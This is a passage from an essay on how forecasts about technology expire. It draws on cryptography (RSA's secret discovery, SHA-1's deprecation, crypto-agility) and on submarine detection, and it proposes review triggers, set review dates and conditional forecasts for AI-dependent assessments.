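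Secrecy can make a forecast out of date on the day someone writes it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, devised essentially the method that became RSA, but the agency did not acknowledge this until 1997. An outside expert in 1974 who predicted that two strangers would always have to share a key in advance to communicate secretly would have been wrong, and a few people at the agency already knew why. More careful research would not have helped. The expert could only have allowed for the possibility of a secret discovery, as a forecaster of submarine detection also has to.

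Vague claims are the hardest to identify as out of date. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reported that the best AI scored 54.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the ARC-AGI series, and described "persistent fundamental limitations" in current systems. On 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize, so the earlier score is clearly out of date. The phrase about limitations includes no number or date, so people can disagree indefinitely about whether it still holds.

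Changing definitions of AI make this worse. Horowitz describes the "AI effect", in which people stop counting an ability as AI once a computer has it. This happened with chess and then with Go. Someone who says real machine intelligence is still far off can therefore repeat the claim every year without having to revise it.

### Warnings that stay the same for decades

Warnings that a balance will be upset can also go out of date when the other side improves. A navy's sonar can get better every year without raising its chance of finding a submarine. Suppose that sonar improves by 1 decibel a year and submarines get quieter by 1 decibel a year. After 30 years both will have improved a thousandfold, and the detection range will be the same. Anyone who looked only at sonar would have had reason each year to warn that submarines were becoming easier to find, and would have been wrong each time.

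If AI then doubled the rate of improvement in sonar for ten years and did nothing for the submarines, the searchers would gain 10 decibels, which would roughly triple their range if sound spreads in all directions. If AI helped both sides equally, the range wouldn't change. The Cold War alarms about radar and very fast submarines failed for different reasons, but in each case people gave too much weight to one impressive development. The stalemate may still end, because submarines could eventually have no machinery left to quieten.

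A long wait doesn't by itself refute a warning. If the yearly chance of a shift is 3 percent, there is a 54 percent chance that 20 years will pass without one. At 30 percent, the chance is less than one in a thousand. Twenty years without a shift are therefore strong evidence against the view that a breakthrough is due at any moment, but hardly any evidence against the view that it is a small but real risk. We can only tell which view a forecaster holds if they give a number.

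Horowitz describes a cycle that can leave opinions about a technology out of date in either direction. Early on, people expect more from the technology than it can deliver. After some failures they trust it too little, even though it continues to improve, and their expectations match its performance only later. Robert Fulton was trying to sell submarines to the Royal Navy about a century before German U-boats justified his hopes. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles, although faster-loading designs were already mature. Some technologies, such as DVD players, skip the cycle, so a forecaster can't use it to determine which stage submarine detection has reached.

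There is good reason to doubt that fast progress on a test will carry over to the sea. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Astra is impressive but suspects that it will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He expects it to do best where a computer can check the answer, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where every move has an immediate result and the record of play is perfect. A computer can also check whether a code has been broken, so his objection should not reassure users of encryption much.

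If a system needed 1,000 attempts to learn a sonar task and each attempt took two days with a real submarine, training would take about five and a half years. A simulator could provide the attempts in an afternoon, but the system would learn the simulator's mistakes about the ocean. Better software also adds only limited detection range. Under the very generous assumption that software 64 times as capable could detect a sound 64 times weaker, the range would grow only eightfold if sound spreads in all directions.

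Some parts of a source go out of date faster than others, so an old source can still be useful. Several of the sources that Horowitz cites on tracking submarines date from 2016 to 2019. Their claims about AI are probably out of date, and their claims about the price and endurance of underwater drones may be too, but seawater still blocks radio. I would trust a sceptical study's physics for decades, its engineering for a few years and its account of AI for months. I would then check which of these its conclusion depends on.

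### Expiry dates and triggers for review

Cryptographers already put expiry dates on some of their judgements, and one case suggests that the practice can work. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint that a digital signature can cover. If somebody can make two files with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. In February 2005 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang showed that making two such files would take much less work than SHA-1's designers had intended, though still more than anyone could manage at the time.

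The following year NIST told US agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures after 2010, a deadline it later extended to the end of 2013. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first pair of different files with the same SHA-1 hash in February 2017, a month after Google's Chrome browser had stopped accepting websites' SHA-1 certificates. Even the extended deadline came three years before the break, although some software that still used SHA-1 malfunctioned when people gave it the two files.

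The discovery of 2005 acted as a trigger, an event that requires a particular person to reopen an assessment and check whether its conclusion still follows. With an ordinary indicator, readers may see a new result and adjust their own estimates slightly, but nobody has to recheck the assessment. For a submarine study, one trigger could be a drone that stays at sea twice as long as the study assumed.

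SHA-1 was a favourable case because the warning was public and the attack became cheaper gradually over 12 years. Outsiders had no comparable warning period for the weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December 2026. A discovery that stays secret won't set off a trigger, so an assessment should also be reviewed on a set date, even if nothing seems to have happened. The shelf-life calculation gives a rough date. If the conclusion depends on AI and AI ability doubles every six months, a review every five years is far too infrequent.

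### Updating the probabilities

Forecasters who revise often tend to be more accurate. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analysed a four-year tournament with almost 500 questions about world events, and found that the best forecasters made frequent, small changes, while weaker ones tended to keep their first answer or make rare, large changes. This doesn't show that frequent updating causes accuracy, because better-informed people may have more reasons to update. Small steps suit questions on which evidence accumulates gradually, but news of a working attack on a code would justify a very large step.

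Somebody also has to update the forecasts. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* is subtitled "a living survey", but the scores it gave in March were far out of date by November. A government could pay a small group to maintain one assessment of submarine detection for 20 years, which would probably be more useful than commissioning a new study from scratch every five years. I know of no such assessment that outsiders can read and score, so the case for it rests mostly on forecasting tournaments about shorter periods.

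Conditional forecasts make updating cheaper, because a change in one premise doesn't require a new study. Imagine that experts estimate the chance of submarines losing their cover by 2045 at three speeds of scientific progress:

| Speed of science | Chance of a shift | Weight in 2026 | Weight after new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 times | 9% | 30% | 40% |
| 10 times | 40% | 10% | 40% |
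| Weighted average | | About 10% | About 21% |

If later measurements show that science is speeding up, a reader can change the weights and get a new answer without consulting the sonar experts again. The numbers here are invented. The method's main weakness is that it covers only the conditions somebody thought of, and experts may not have reliable views about a world in which science advances ten times faster.

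### Plans that don't need an exact date

Pruet and colleagues observe that much of the argument about far more capable AI has narrowed to whether it will arrive in two years or ten. Both are short compared with the time it takes to change the institutions that keep countries secure. They also warn that waiting for certainty can create "a period of false stability", in which costly preparations seem premature because experts disagree. A plan that works in either case avoids much of this problem.

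The best example is crypto-agility, the ability to swap encryption quickly. A crypto-agile organisation knows where it uses each encryption method and can replace it without rebuilding everything else. Otto reports that the NSA's advisory of December 2026 stressed replaceability as much as strength, because equipment bought today may rely on the same encryption method for years. The NSA told operators to list their public-key methods and identify equipment that nobody can update.

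Under Mosca's inequality, an organisation with 10-year secrets and a seven-year migration is safe as long as a break is at least 17 years away. If agility cuts the migration to one year, 11 years is enough, so the organisation's forecast of the break can be wrong by six more years without exposing anything.

Agility also creates a risk, because software that can change codes may let an attacker choose a weak one. In March 2015, researchers described an attack called FREAK, which made many browsers and websites use weak keys left over from American export rules of the 1990s. TLS 1.3, the version of the web's security protocol that NSA recommends, removes many such old options. Agility also helps only if there is a better code to switch to.

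There is still little evidence that agility works. Chris Hickman, who told Otto that agility should be the priority, is an executive at Keyfactor, which sells products for managing encryption. We should have better evidence over the next few years, when we can compare how long agile and ordinary organisations take to replace the codes named in the December warnings.

A navy can't replace a submarine's hull in a year, but it can leave space and electrical power for equipment that nobody has designed yet, invest in decoys, and keep some nuclear weapons that don't depend on the sea. The United States will be ordering Columbia-class submarines until fiscal year 2035, and could review the assumptions about detection before each order. But if it cancelled later submarines because of a false warning, an attacker would have fewer to find, and the fleet could become more vulnerable.
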